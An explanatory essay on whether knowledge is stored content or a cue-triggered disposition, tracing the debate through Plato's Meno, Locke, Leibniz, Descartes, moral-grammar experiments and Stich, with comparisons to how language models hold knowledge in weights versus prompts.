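# Whether stored knowledge can be told apart from dispositions that a cue brings out, in minds and in trained models

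## Where knowledge comes from and what form it takes

Nativism is the view that people have some knowledge or ideas that they did not learn, while empiricism holds that all knowledge comes from experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness*, Plato was the first Western philosopher to address this dispute directly, in the *Meno*, probably written about 385 BC. In the dialogue, Socrates questions a slave who has never studied geometry until he reaches the correct answer to a geometry problem. Nativists treat the lesson as a key example, but it is hard to say what the slave had in his mind before the questioning began. The same difficulty arises with language models. When a question brings out an answer, the model may have stored that answer, it may only have had the capacity to work it out, or the question may have revealed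 it.

### The geometry lesson

Meno has tried three times to define virtue, and Socrates has refuted him each time. Meno complains that a person who doesn't know what a thing is can't look for it, or recognise it if he finds it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which a person cannot inquire into what he knows, because he has no need to, or into what he does not know, because he cannot tell what to look for. Socrates answers it with a claim he says he heard from priests and poets, that the soul is immortal and has already learned everything, so what people call learning is recollection. Meno asks for proof, and Socrates sends for one of Meno's slaves, a boy who grew up in the household and speaks Greek.

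In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet, and a boy works out that its area is four square feet. Socrates asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be, and the boy says they would be twice as long. But sides of four feet give sixteen square feet, which is four times the original area. The right length must be between two and four feet, so the boy tries three, which gives nine square feet instead of eight. He then admits that he does not know.

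Socrates now puts four of the two-foot squares together and draws a diagonal across each, so that the four diagonals enclose a tilted square. Each diagonal cuts a small square in half, so the tilted square contains four halves of two square feet each, or eight square feet in all. Its side is the diagonal of the original square. In modern notation the length is √(2² + 2²) = 2√2, about 2.83 feet. No fraction equals that number, so the boy could never have found it by trying one length after another. Socrates invites him to point to the line if he would rather not calculate.

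Socrates concludes that the boy had the truth in him all along, because he gave his own opinions and nobody had ever taught him geometry. Socrates says these true opinions have now been "stirred up in him, as in a dream", and that if someone asked the boy the same things often enough in different forms, he would come to know them as well as anyone. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare lay out this argument in numbered premises. One is that the boy did not know the answer at the start, which is easy to grant because he got it wrong twice. Another, which draws most of the doubt about the scene, is that he answered from his own opinions and nobody told him what to say.

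Sceptics say that Socrates' questions gave the boy the answer. Socrates draws the decisive line himself and supplies the word "diagonal", and the boy does not understand when first asked about the size of the new figure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato: Meno* grants that the questions are leading and that Socrates eventually shows the answer in the form of a question. It still gives the boy some credit, because he understands the reasoning and sees that the answer follows from things he already believed. His mistakes also show that he was doing more than agreeing, since nobody suggested to him that doubling the area doubles the side.

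On that account, the boy brought a capacity and some ordinary beliefs about squares and numbers to the lesson. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, used Plato's *Meno* to support his idea of tacit knowing, knowledge that people rely on but cannot fully put into words. Simpson (2026) assesses that interpretation in *Tacit Knowing in Plato’s Meno*.

The boy may also have had something to contribute, even if the questions gave away the line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies an argument from Leibniz, the German philosopher who defended innate ideas around 1700. The boy saw one set of squares scratched in the dirt, but he ends up knowing something about every such set, and no single drawing contains that. The argument would be stronger if Socrates had tested this knowledge, but the boy only says "Certainly" when Socrates states the general result for him.

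The argument about the boy's past also has a gap. Meno vouches that no one taught the boy geometry, but a person can learn without a teacher, and a boy who had looked at tiled floors might have learned a good deal about squares. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Meno uses "taught" and "learned" as if they were the same thing.

Scholars disagree about what Plato thought the boy in the *Meno* had. Bronstein and Schwab (2019), in *Is Plato an Innatist in the Meno?*, describe the standard reading, that people are born with latent knowledge. Gail Fine, a historian of ancient philosophy, holds that Plato thought the soul had knowledge before birth and lost it on entering the body. Bronstein and Schwab defend a third reading, that people are born with contents they do not yet know but can come to know. The text gives some support to each side. Socrates infers at one point that the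 boy had innate knowledge and at another that he had innate true beliefs, but near the end of the dialogue he and Meno agree that people have neither by nature.

### Two questions about the same knowledge

The question "what did the boy have?" is hard to answer partly because it combines two questions. The question of origin is whether the knowledge is innate, meaning not acquired by learning, or acquired. What "not acquired by learning" amounts to is also disputed. The question of form is what the knowledge consists of while its owner is not using it.

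Knowledge may take the form of an inscribed principle, which is content that a system stores as such and consults or uses when it responds. Stored content is a kind of representation, something inside a system that stands for something else and can be right or wrong about it, as a map can be about a town. Knowledge may also take the form of a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Fragile glass tends to break when struck, and it is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. This tendency comes from the way its atoms hold together, and the glass needs no stored instruction to break. In a mind, the response need not be visible from outside. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) includes tendencies to think and to have certain conscious experiences as well as tendencies to act.

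*Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief* (Rose and Schaffer, 2012) discusses the example of Kate, who has memorised the year in which Queen Elizabeth died. The question comes up in her history test, but before she can recall the date, the teacher announces that one minute is left, and she panics. Kate learned the date, so the origin of her knowledge is clear, and it is natural to say that she has it stored. She also has a disposition to write "1603" when asked, which panic can block. So anyone with stored content will have dispositions too. The dispute about form is over whether stored content lies behind the dispositions or whether having the knowledge is just having the dispositions.

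The two questions give four combinations.

| | Inscribed principle | Disposition |
|---|---|---|
| **Innate** | A truth of geometry that the soul has always held, as Socrates describes it | An inborn way of reasoning that no stored thought spells out, as Leibniz suggested |
| **Acquired** | A memorised date, as in Rose and Schaffer's example | The ability to ride a bicycle |

The examples illustrate what would belong in each cell, and all of them are open to dispute. Some would say that riding a bicycle depends on stored representations of balance and speed. But knowing where knowledge came from does not settle what form it takes, and knowing its form does not settle its origin. If Meno is right that the boy had never learned any geometry, the boy might still have had either a stored theorem or only an aptitude for seeing such things. If the sceptics are right that he got the answer from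 Socrates, he could have acquired either a sentence about diagonals that he can now repeat or an ability to double any square.

Keeping the questions apart also shows that an empiricist can accept an inborn capacity to learn geometry, but not inborn knowledge of its theorems. Stich (2011), in *The Idea of Innateness*, points out that David Hume, an eighteenth-century empiricist, needed an inborn faculty to explain how people form beliefs about matters of fact.

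Showing that a belief is inborn doesn't show that it is justified, since an inborn belief could be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a critic of the seventeenth-century nativists who asked whether innate ideas might be like the wild growth on a field that farmers burn off before planting a crop.

A cue is any input that brings out a response, whether or not it supplies some of the content. A trigger is a cue that supplies little or none of the content. Asking Kate "What year did Queen Elizabeth die?" is close to a pure trigger, because the date is not in the question. Asking her "She died in 1603, didn't she?" is a cue that supplies the answer. Stich suggests taking Socrates' questions as a trigger, like the switch that starts a tape recording, while the sceptics think they were much more like the second question to Kate.

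### What "from the outset" means for a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it. It takes in some text and computes a probability for each word or piece of a word (a "token") that could come next. To do this it turns the text into lists of numbers and transforms them in many successive layers. The adjustable numbers, which determine what each layer does, are the weights. The numbers that the layers compute for a particular text are the activations. If x is the text so far and θ stands for all the weights, the network computes

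p(next token | x, θ).

A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

Training sets the weights, which start out random. In the main stage, pretraining, a program runs the network on an enormous amount of text and checks what probability p it gave to the token that really came next. The penalty is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p shrinks. The program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty:

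θ_new = θ − η∇L,

where L is the average penalty, ∇L collects the slope of L with respect to each weight, and η is a small step size. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of a model that has already been trained, for example on samples of good answers. It belongs to what developers call post-training. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international scientific report, describes post-training as refining models for specific tasks, and as a growing focus of the effort to improve them.

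A prompt is the text given to the model, including any instructions that a company has placed before the user's words. It affects the model's activations but not its weights. Ku, Griffiths and Chan, researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton, distinguish in-weight learning, which changes the weights permanently, from in-context learning, in which a model temporarily uses information held in its activations.

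"Present from the outset" is ambiguous for a trained model, because the outset could be the start of training or the start of a conversation. Suppose someone asks a model how to double the area of a square, and it replies that the new square's side is the old square's diagonal. The model acquired whatever lies behind that reply during training, since a network with random weights would have produced gibberish. But whatever the weights contribute was in place before the conversation began, since the user's question did not change them. One person might therefore call the knowledge built in and another might call it learned, even if they agree about every fact. Instructions in the prompt add a small complication, because they can be present before the user types anything but are not in the weights.

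Plato's theory of recollection has a similar ambiguity. Socrates first says that the soul learned everything in earlier lives, so the boy acquired his geometry but also brought it with him into this life. After the lesson, he says instead that the soul is always in a state of having learned. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the second version would leave no moment at which the learning took place, and only that version starts to look like a theory of innate ideas.

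Comparisons with biology disagree about which of a model's two starting points, if either, matches human birth. Ku and colleagues liken changes in the weights to genetic evolution, and use of the prompt to an animal's flexibility within its lifetime, which makes the start of a conversation look like birth. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, placed pretraining between human evolution and human on-the-spot learning, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On his comparison, nothing corresponds exactly to birth. Ku and colleagues use their analogy for a narrower purpose, to predict when a network will rely on its weights and when on its context. Since both comparisons are analogies, it is safer to say which starting point is meant.

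None of this settles what form a model's knowledge takes. Training adjusts the model's weights until its predictions improve, without anyone entering a sentence about diagonals. The resulting model might contain something that works as a stored fact, or it might only tend to give the right reply.

### Behavioural and structural evidence

Behavioural evidence shows what a system does when it receives different inputs. Socrates relied on it, but he had only one pupil's answers to one series of questions. He could easily have drawn a line from a corner of the two-foot square to the middle of an opposite side and asked whether a square built on that line had an area of eight square feet. Its area is five, so if the boy had agreed just as readily, his agreement about the diagonal would count for little. Or Socrates could have come back the next day and asked him to double a square with sides of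 five feet. Success would show that the boy now had a method, but not whether he had it before the lesson.

Behaviour also doesn't always show what form knowledge takes. A child who has memorised that 7 × 8 = 56 and a child who quickly adds up seven eights will both say 56. The answer alone doesn't show which child memorised it, though their speed or their mistakes with larger numbers might.

Structural evidence is evidence about what is inside a system and how its parts work. For people and animals, it comes from studies of the brain. For a language model, researchers with access to the network can read every weight and activation. They can also use tools such as probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property off the activations, and steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations to see how the output changes. But researchers can read all the numbers without understanding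 them, and a pattern that matches a fact may play no part in producing the answer.

Another practical advantage of studying models is that a researcher can reload the same weights and ask a different question in a new conversation. Nothing carries over from the earlier conversation unless someone puts it in the prompt. Socrates could not reset the boy in Plato's Meno this way, so his earlier questions could affect the boy's later answers.

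## Principles written in the mind, and Locke's objection

In Romans 2:15, Paul writes that Gentiles who never received the law of Moses still have its demands "written on their hearts". Seventeenth-century English churchmen read the verse as a claim about the human mind. Benjamin Whichcote, a Cambridge preacher, spoke of moral "truths of first inscription", which people recognise as true as soon as someone states them. On this view, the inscribed principles are innate, and anyone who breaks them acts against principles of his own.

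Samuel Rickless sets out the case for innate principles in his chapter of Newman's *The Cambridge Companion to Locke's Essay* (2007). Nativists held that all knowledge rests on a few "speculative" principles, such as that nothing comes from nothing, or that the same thing cannot both be and not be. These principles hold everywhere and necessarily, whereas experience only shows what happened on particular occasions. People also don't invent them at will, as they do mermaids. Nativists concluded that the principles must be in the mind from the start. They said the same of "practical" principles, the basic rules of morality, and feared that without them moral disagreement could grow until it broke up whole societies.

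In *De Veritate* (1624), Lord Herbert of Cherbury argued that nature has inscribed certain "common notions" in everyone except the mad and the weak-minded. He gave six marks for recognising them: they come before other truths, they do not depend on other truths, everyone accepts them, they are certain, they help to preserve human life, and people assent to them immediately. The five he listed are all religious: there is a supreme God, people ought to worship him, virtue joined with piety is the best worship, people must repent of their sins, and reward or punishment follows this life. Herbert thought experience only triggers these notions, which stay inactive until objects stimulate them.

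Edward Stillingfleet, later bishop of Worcester, attributed people's agreement about God to human nature. He argued that an effect found all over the world must have an equally widespread cause, and he thought nothing else qualified. The argument is reasonable if the agreement is real and nothing else explains it as well.

### Moral grammar

A rule that people follow without being able to state it would be better evidence of innate principles than a creed, because their parents and preachers could hardly have taught it in words. In *Universal Moral Grammar* (2007), John Mikhail, an American law professor, proposed that people have such rules. He took the idea from Noam Chomsky's theory that children have inborn principles of grammar. Speakers can hear that a sentence is wrong without knowing which rule it breaks, and Mikhail thinks people judge actions in a similar way.

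The evidence comes from stories about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone acts. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman, Young, Mikhail and colleagues (2007) presented four versions to several thousand people online. In each version, saving the five results in one other person's death.

| Case | What happens | The one death | Share who found the act permissible |
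|---|---|---|---|
| Denise | She turns the trolley onto a side track where one person is standing | Side effect | About 85% |
| Frank | He pushes a large man off a footbridge, and the man's body stops the trolley | Means | About 12% |
| Ned | He turns the trolley onto a loop that leads back to the five, and a large man on the loop stops it | Means | About 56% |
| Oscar | He turns the trolley onto the same kind of loop, where a heavy object stops it, but a man is standing in front of the object | Side effect | About 72% |

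The pattern roughly follows the principle of double effect, an old rule of Catholic moral theology. The rule allows an act that causes harm if the harm is a side effect and not the aim or the means, if the good outweighs it, and if there is no better option. Most people who judged Denise and Frank differently could not give a reason that explained the difference.

Mikhail proposes that listeners turn the story into a structured description before they judge it. They work out the order of events and what causes what, mark each effect as good or bad, and assume that the agent is aiming at the good effect. This lets them classify the death as a means or a side effect, even though the story uses neither term. The rules then apply to this description.

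On its own, Frank's case is weak evidence for such a rule, because people may simply recoil from pushing a man to his death. Ned and Oscar make a better comparison, since neither touches anyone and both turn a trolley onto a loop. But approval of their actions differs by only about 16 percentage points, and more than half of respondents approved of what Ned did, which the principle forbids. If people have the rule, they weigh it against other considerations.

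Awad, Dsouza, Shariff and colleagues (2020) put three similar cases to a much wider public in *Universals and Variations in Moral Decisions Made in 42 Countries by 70,000 Participants*. People in every country were most willing to accept turning the trolley onto a side track, less willing to accept turning it onto a loop where a man's body would stop it, and least willing to accept pushing a man into its path. The share of people who accepted each act varied a good deal between countries. The researchers inferred that basic features of thinking explain the shared order better than culture does. Stillingfleet had argued in much the same way from the general belief in God.

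Shaun Nichols, a philosopher who works with experimental methods, argues that people can learn rules of this kind. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar, Lopez and colleagues considered a child who has to work out how far a prohibition reaches. A narrow rule might forbid only bringing about some outcome, while a wide rule also forbids letting it happen. If examples of violations come at random from whatever the rule forbids, the probability of seeing n particular examples under a rule h is

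P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ,

where |h| is the number of kinds of act that the rule forbids. Suppose the narrow rule forbids 10 kinds and the wide one forbids those and 10 more. If a child sees four violations and all of them fall under the narrow rule, they are (1/10)⁴ ÷ (1/20)⁴ = 2⁴ = 16 times as probable under the narrow rule as under the wide one. If the wide rule were the real one, it would be a strange coincidence that nobody had ever scolded the child for letting something happen.

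The researchers looked at records of what parents say to young children and found that nearly all the examples concerned things that someone had done. They also taught adults made-up rules by showing them sample violations. Many of the adults inferred the narrow rule from a single example of someone producing an outcome. But by the calculation above, one example should favour that rule by only two to one, so the adults seem to have expected narrow rules already. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Empiricism and the Bias for Act-Based Rules*, tested whether experience could produce that expectation. People who had first learned three rules against letting things happen were more likely to interpret the next rule as forbidding that too.

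These experiments weaken the claim that only an inborn rule could explain such fine distinctions. They do less to explain the difference between Ned and Oscar, because both men cause a death and the experiments mostly concerned doing and allowing. A learner must also be able to think of both rules before weighing them, and a nativist can ask where that ability comes from. Nichols and Mikhail mainly disagree about where the rules come from, and a child who learned a rule from examples might still end up with a principle written in the mind.

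### Locke on universal consent

John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) opens with an attack on innate principles. His reasons were partly political. *Innate Ideas*, a set of university lecture notes, traces the book to a discussion among five or six friends. One of them later said the discussion was about morality and revealed religion. Locke had lived through a civil war in which people claimed that God had told them directly what was true. He complained that a teacher who persuades his followers that some principles are innate and beyond question can make them accept whatever suits his purpose.

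Locke takes universal consent to be the nativists' main argument and makes two replies. The first is that agreement would not prove a truth innate if people could have reached it some other way, and he thinks they could. A child knows that sweet is not bitter long before it can talk, because it has tasted both and noticed the difference. Similarly, he thinks people accept "Whatever is, is" because, once they have the ideas, they can see how the ideas are related. Samuel Parker, an Oxford don, had suggested a different explanation in 1666, that people agree a whole is greater than its part because every visible thing they have come across has been an example of it.

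Locke's second reply is that there is no universal consent. Young children and people with severe mental disabilities have never had the thought that the same thing cannot both be and not be, and Locke could find no better candidate for an innate truth. Some commentators accuse him of a fallacy here. If "everyone assents to it, so it is innate" is the nativist's rule, then the absence of assent does not show that a truth is not innate. But Rickless argues that Locke was using the converse rule, which he believed his opponents accepted. With I for "the principle is innate" and A for "everyone assents to it", his argument is

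I → A; not A; therefore not I.

That argument is valid, but its first premise is open to doubt. Peter Carruthers points out in *The Empiricist Case Against Nativism* that human beings have ten toes by nature, even though some people have more or fewer. A principle could likewise be innate in the species even if some people lack it. Children are a harder case for the nativist, because all of them seem to lack these principles at first.

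Defenders of innate principles usually answered that everyone assents to them on coming to the use of reason. If this means that people discover the principles by reasoning, Locke replies, then theorems would be as innate as axioms, since people discover theorems by reasoning too. He also finds it odd that anyone should need to reason their way to something already engraved on their mind. If it means that people notice the principles at the age when they begin to reason, Locke says it is false, since children reason about many things for years before they think of any such maxim, and some adults never think of one. Even if the timing were right, it would prove little. If children first assented to these maxims when they learned to speak, nobody would take that as evidence that the maxims were innate.

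Whichcote and his follower Henry More relied instead on the fact that people assent to a principle as soon as they hear it and understand its terms. Locke replies that people also assent at once to "white is not black", "a square is not a circle" and countless similar statements. If quick assent is the test of innateness, all of these are innate, and so are the ideas of white and black, which come through the eyes. He gives the example of a child who does not know that three and four make seven because it cannot yet count to seven and lacks the idea of equality. Once it has those ideas, it assents. Locke adds that if people need to hear a principle before they will accept it, that is a sign that they did not already know it.

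### The dilemma

A nativist could reply that the principle is in the child's mind but the child has not noticed it yet. Locke says it is "near a contradiction" to speak of truths imprinted on a soul that does not perceive them. In *Innatism and the Stoa*, Dominic Scott spells out the premise behind this, that a proposition is in a mind at a given time only if the mind is conscious of it then or was conscious of it earlier. Raffaella De Rosa calls this premise the awareness principle.

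Locke thinks it is impossible for a child to already have a truth without noticing it. If the nativist instead says only that the child is able to come to know the truth, Locke replies that every truth people learn would then be innate, as would every truth they could have learned but never did. The claim would be trivial, because it would only restate in grand language that people have a capacity to learn, which nobody has ever denied.

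The boy in Plato's *Meno*, for example, had never thought about the diagonal of a square before his lesson. If he "had" the answer only because he could come to see it, then he also had every other theorem he was clever enough to follow. Locke doubts that mathematicians would believe all their diagrams were copies of characters already engraved on their minds.

Plato's own theory of recollection avoids the dilemma. Scott observes that it satisfies Locke's principle, which allows for awareness in the past. But Plato's theory requires a previous life, and a theory of innate knowledge without one seems to fail.

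Rickless finds that Locke was inconsistent about whether past awareness of an idea is enough for it to count as in the mind. Some of Locke's arguments need the stricter claim that a mind is conscious now of everything in it, but in the second edition he added a passage allowing for ideas that a person can revive by memory. He then needed to show that children had never been aware of the supposed principles, which is harder than showing that they are unaware of them now.

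### Inclinations and truths

Locke thinks the case for innate moral principles is even weaker, because moral rules need reasons. He argues this in a separate chapter of the *Essay*, *No Innate Practical Principles*. Anyone who asked why the same thing cannot both be and not be would seem to have lost his senses, but someone who had never heard the golden rule could sensibly ask why he should follow it. People also give different reasons for the same rule. Locke says a Christian would keep his promises because God requires it, a follower of Hobbes because the state will punish him otherwise, and an ancient philosopher because breaking them is beneath human dignity.

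Locke treats what people do as the best guide to what they think. He concludes that thieves deal fairly with one another only because a gang cannot hold together otherwise, since the same thieves will rob the next honest man they meet. Their fairness therefore doesn't show, as a nativist might suppose, that even thieves know what justice is. Locke also collects reports of whole societies that did terrible things without shame. Some of these are doubtful travellers' tales, but others are familiar, such as the Greek and Roman practice of leaving unwanted infants outside to die.

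Locke knows that people can break a rule they accept, so he argues from breaches that a whole society openly allows. If God had written a law in everyone's mind, everyone would know the law and the punishment for breaking it, and a whole nation could hardly ignore both with a clear conscience. This again assumes that people must be aware of whatever is innate. A nativist who denies that assumption can say that the knowledge was there but custom kept it from having any effect.

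Locke replies that if custom and education can hide the principles, they ought to be clearest in children, who have had the least of either, yet children show no sign of them. He also explains why adults mistake learned rules for innate ones. Children learn the rules from nurses and parents too early to remember being taught, so as adults they conclude that the rules came from God or nature. After writing this, Locke learned of Herbert's list and consulted it. He accepts that the five notions are true but doubts that they pass Herbert's own tests. Whole nations have doubted some of them, and people disagree about what "virtue" means. If virtue is whatever pleases God, the third notion means only that God is pleased when people do what pleases him, and nobody can learn from that what to do.

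Locke does accept that some practical tendencies are innate. He says nature has given everyone a desire for happiness and an aversion to misery, and that people find some things welcome and others unwelcome from the very beginning. But he calls these "inclinations of the appetite to good, not impressions of truth on the understanding". An inclination moves a person toward something and cannot be true or false. To know a truth, a person has to understand it. Locke's example is the command "Parents, preserve and cherish your children", which is also neither true nor false. It becomes a truth only if it is restated as the claim that parents have a *duty* to preserve their children. Locke thinks nobody can understand duty without the ideas of a law, a lawmaker and punishment, so this truth could be innate only if all those ideas were innate too.

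Locke even counts natural inclinations as evidence against innate knowledge. They constantly influence what people do, and everyone can see this. If nature had also imprinted truths to guide the understanding, he would expect their influence to be equally obvious.

In the terms used earlier, Locke accepts innate dispositions of the will but denies innate inscribed principles. He could therefore accept an inborn horror of pushing a man off a bridge. He would have more trouble accepting an inborn distinction between Ned and Oscar, because it depends on how the death is connected with the agent's plan. Locke still thinks morality is more than convention. He distinguishes an innate law from a law of nature, which people do not know at birth but can discover by using their faculties properly.

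### What the dilemma refutes

The dilemma works well against the idea that babies are already conscious of a set of principles, but Locke's main opponents did not believe that. Henry More denied that ideas stand in the mind like the red letters in an almanac, and compared the mind to someone who hears the first few words of a song and recalls the rest. Descartes told Hobbes that calling an idea innate meant only that people have a faculty for summoning it up. Rickless calls this dispositional nativism, because it holds that people are born with a disposition to form the idea. He defends Locke against the charge of inventing an opponent, since real authors did use the arguments from consent that Locke rebuts. He concludes that Locke defeats the naive kind of nativism and leaves the burden of proof with anyone who defends the dispositional kind.

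De Rosa thinks this gives Locke too much credit. The first half of the dilemma depends on the awareness principle, which dispositional nativists reject. Carruthers gives a simple counterexample to a strict version of that principle. A person who cannot recall his mother's birthday for an hour still knows it during that hour. The example does not refute Locke's more careful version, because the person was once aware of the date.

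A better objection comes from what Locke says about memory. He explains that remembered ideas are not literally stored anywhere, and that having an idea in memory means having the power to revive it with a sense of having had it before. On that account, Kate's memory of the year Queen Elizabeth died is a disposition rather than an inscription. But if a mere power to bring back an idea is enough to put that idea in the mind, it is hard to see why a power to produce it for the first time is not. De Rosa, in a review of *The Cambridge Companion to Locke's "Essay Concerning Human Understanding"*, agrees with Rickless on this point and says that Locke begs the question against Descartes. Locke could insist that a memory differs because the idea came from past experience, but the two sides disagree about whether every idea has to come from experience.

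De Rosa had argued in a dissertation, *Innate Ideas and Intentionality Descartes Vs Locke* (2002), that the circle runs through the whole *Essay*. Locke's support for the awareness principle is in Book II, where he explains how experience supplies all our ideas. So when he attacks nativism in Book I, he assumes the empiricism that the attack should help establish. On De Rosa's reading, Descartes has independent grounds for rejecting the principle, because he thinks the senses supply too little to explain the content of some ideas.

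The second half of the dilemma treats all capacities as alike. Scott separates a bare capacity to form whatever beliefs experience suggests from a predisposition to form certain beliefs rather than others. Blank paper has only a bare capacity, since any sentence can be written on it equally well. Kate was able to learn that the queen died in 1603, but she would never have arrived at that date without being told it or reading it. If people tend to arrive at certain principles whatever their experience, then those principles differ from the date. A nativist can therefore call some learnable truths innate without calling them all innate.

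Locke might answer that a predisposition is one of the natural faculties he already accepts. De Rosa replies that this answer would damage Locke's position as much as his opponents'. If inborn faculties are no different from inborn dispositions to form particular ideas, then empiricists are nativists. If they are different, Locke has not shown that dispositional nativism is trivial. Leibniz, who answered the *Essay* chapter by chapter, responded more directly by denying the awareness principle.

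Innate knowledge also doesn't have to be present at birth. Carruthers compares it with pubic hair, which is innate although it appears only at puberty. A belief could likewise appear at some stage of a child's growth, perhaps after some experience triggers it. Locke's remarks about the use of reason show at most that one proposed time for its appearance was wrong. They don't count against the general idea that knowledge might develop on an inborn schedule.

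Rickless and De Rosa also disagree about whether hidden principles would be useful. Locke says that if people can be ignorant of what is innate, there is no point in insisting on it, and Rickless thinks this objection has some force. De Rosa answers with an example from Descartes, who thought that a latent idea of a triangle allows people to recognise the rough triangles they see, even if they never become aware of the idea. The example seems to show that a hidden idea can be useful, but Locke was mostly attacking principles that people used to settle arguments about religion and morals, and people can't appeal to a principle they have never noticed.

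Who has the burden of proof depends on the rest of the *Essay*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Locke's positive case rests on simplicity. Both sides agree that people learn from experience, so if experience is enough to explain what they know, there is no reason to add innate principles. Carruthers accepts that Locke would win if the two explanations were equally good, but doubts that they are. Locke says that people form a general idea by noticing what several things have in common. But to notice that Peter, Paul and Mary are all freckled, a person must already be able to tell freckled people from others, and that ability looks very like the idea Locke was trying to explain.

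Moral grammar raises a difficulty that Locke did not foresee, because people who distinguish Ned from Oscar may never have been aware of any rule about means and side effects. If they have such a rule, the awareness principle is false, even if they learned the rule from examples, as Nichols proposes. An empiricist who wants to explain trolley judgements by unconscious learning therefore has to give up Locke's main argument against innate principles.

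In *The Real Challenge of Locke's Critique of Nativism* (2010), De Rosa still thinks that Locke left nativists with a serious problem. They must say what the hidden structure of thought is, and in particular why anyone should describe it in "intentional" terms, that is, as being about something. Mikhail has the same problem. Someone who condemns Frank and excuses Denise may have an unconscious rule against using a death as a means, or their mind may sort such cases as the rule would without containing any statement of it.

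## Innate knowledge as a disposition that experience triggers

Locke's dilemma leaves room for dispositional nativism. Descartes had explained this view about forty years before Locke's *Essay*, writing that he called ideas innate in the same sense that people call gout innate in certain families. Babies in those families do not suffer from gout in the womb, but they are born with "a certain disposition or liability" to get it.

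Leibniz, replying to Locke in the *New Essays* of 1703–1705, compared the mind to a block of marble whose veins already mark out a figure. A sculptor could carve one figure as easily as another from uniform marble, but here he only has to chip away the stone that hides the figure. His work is necessary but contributes little to the shape. Leibniz thought people come to know necessary truths, such as those of arithmetic, in a similar way. The senses give the mind an occasion to attend to these truths, which it draws out of itself.

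Descartes compares innate ideas to gout, which appears in its own time, and this explains how an innate idea can be absent in infancy. Leibniz's comparison to veined marble is more about how much of the result comes from outside, since marble never turns into a statue by itself. Stich develops a separate account of innateness from each line of thought. He asks that any account allow some beliefs to be innate without making all of them innate.

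### Defining an innate disease

Stich builds on Descartes' comparison of innate ideas to inherited disease by imagining a disease that always has the same obvious symptoms. As gout shows, a person can have a disease innately without having symptoms at birth. The definition therefore has to say that the person *would* have the symptoms if he were old enough. "If he is old enough, he has the symptoms" is too weak, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first half is false, so every child who is still too young would have the disease.

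Now suppose a baby catches a bacterial infection that causes no symptoms until puberty. From then on, it is true that the child would have symptoms if he were at puberty, yet he caught the disease and was not born with it. Stich therefore requires the conditional to have been true since the beginning of the person's life, which he places some time before birth. A cure causes another difficulty. If symptoms normally appear at ten and a doctor cures the child at five, the child had the disease for five years, but it was never true that he would have symptoms at ten. Stich adds a hedge to allow for this, and the finished definition is roughly as follows:

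A disease is innate in a person at time t if and only if it has been true throughout his life up to t that, at the right age, he has the symptoms or would have them in the normal course of events.

The same qualification applies to ordinary dispositions. A sugar lump sealed in wax is still soluble, because "soluble" only means that it would dissolve in water under normal conditions.

Stich's definition depends heavily on what counts as "normal." Suppose some people fall ill after swallowing enough of a certain chemical. If the chemical is rare, they seem to be susceptible to a disease that is not innate. If it occurs naturally in the local drinking water, it is hard to say whether the disease is innate or they are only susceptible to it. If the chemical is the nitrogen in the air, the disease seems innate. Stich doesn't count this vagueness against his definition, because the ordinary idea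 of an innate disease is vague in the same cases.

### From diseases to beliefs

Stich defines an innate belief by taking his definition of an innate disease and replacing the symptoms with the belief. He includes beliefs that a person is not currently thinking about, such as the belief that his left thumb is smaller than the pyramid of Cheops. The definition answers Locke's point about children, since a person can have a belief innately years before believing it.

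Counting a belief as innate whenever children come to hold it in the normal course of events also makes far too many beliefs innate. Children normally come to believe that night follows day, that dropped things fall and that water quenches thirst. These are standard examples of beliefs learned from experience, but every normal child has the relevant experience. The problem is worse for beliefs than for diseases because a child can learn what to believe from a normal environment. Air and gravity may be necessary for gout to develop, but they aren't a source of information about what gout is like.

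Stich then tries counting any physically possible course of experience as normal, including a childhood in total darkness, without gravity or without water. The belief about night and day then no longer counts as innate, but probably no other belief does either. A person can't believe that everything is identical with itself without the concept of identity, and Stich suspects that for any concept, some possible upbringing would leave a child without it.

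He suggests two ways out. One is to call a belief *conditionally innate* if anyone with enough experience to acquire a certain concept is disposed to form the belief, whatever that experience was. Whichcote's principles, which people accept as soon as they understand the words, might qualify. The danger is that having the concept may already include having the belief. Someone with no true beliefs about armadillos, for example, would not have the concept of an armadillo. If having a concept requires having the belief, then when we call the belief conditionally innate, we are saying only that people who have the belief have it.

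A useful example would therefore need a belief that its concepts do not already contain. Stich tries "7 + 5 = 12", because Kant held that the concepts of seven, five and addition do not contain the answer. But Frege tried to derive arithmetic from logic and definitions, and Quine doubted that truths that depend only on meaning form a distinct class. Stich's best example thus depends on an unsettled dispute.

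His other suggestion is to count a course of experience as normal if it is enough for the person to acquire some belief or other. An innate belief would then be one that a person is disposed to form given any such experience. Khalidi (2002), in *Nature and Nurture in Cognition*, finds this unclear. If the experience must be enough for every belief, then every belief is innate. If it need only be enough for one, it might be very limited, since a child needs little experience to believe that there is food in front of it. An innate belief that needs a particular trigger might never appear after such limited experience, and the definition would wrongly exclude it.

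The gout comparison works better for concepts if having a concept means only being able to tell some things from others. A researcher can train a baby to respond to red things only if the baby can already tell red from other colours. In this weaker sense, some concepts are innate, because most animals can learn to respond to some stimuli from birth. But Stich notes that people can also learn to tell a Rubens from a Monet, and it seems silly to explain this by an inborn sense of the difference. He leaves open why the explanation is plausible for colours and not for painters.

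### Comparing what goes in with what comes out

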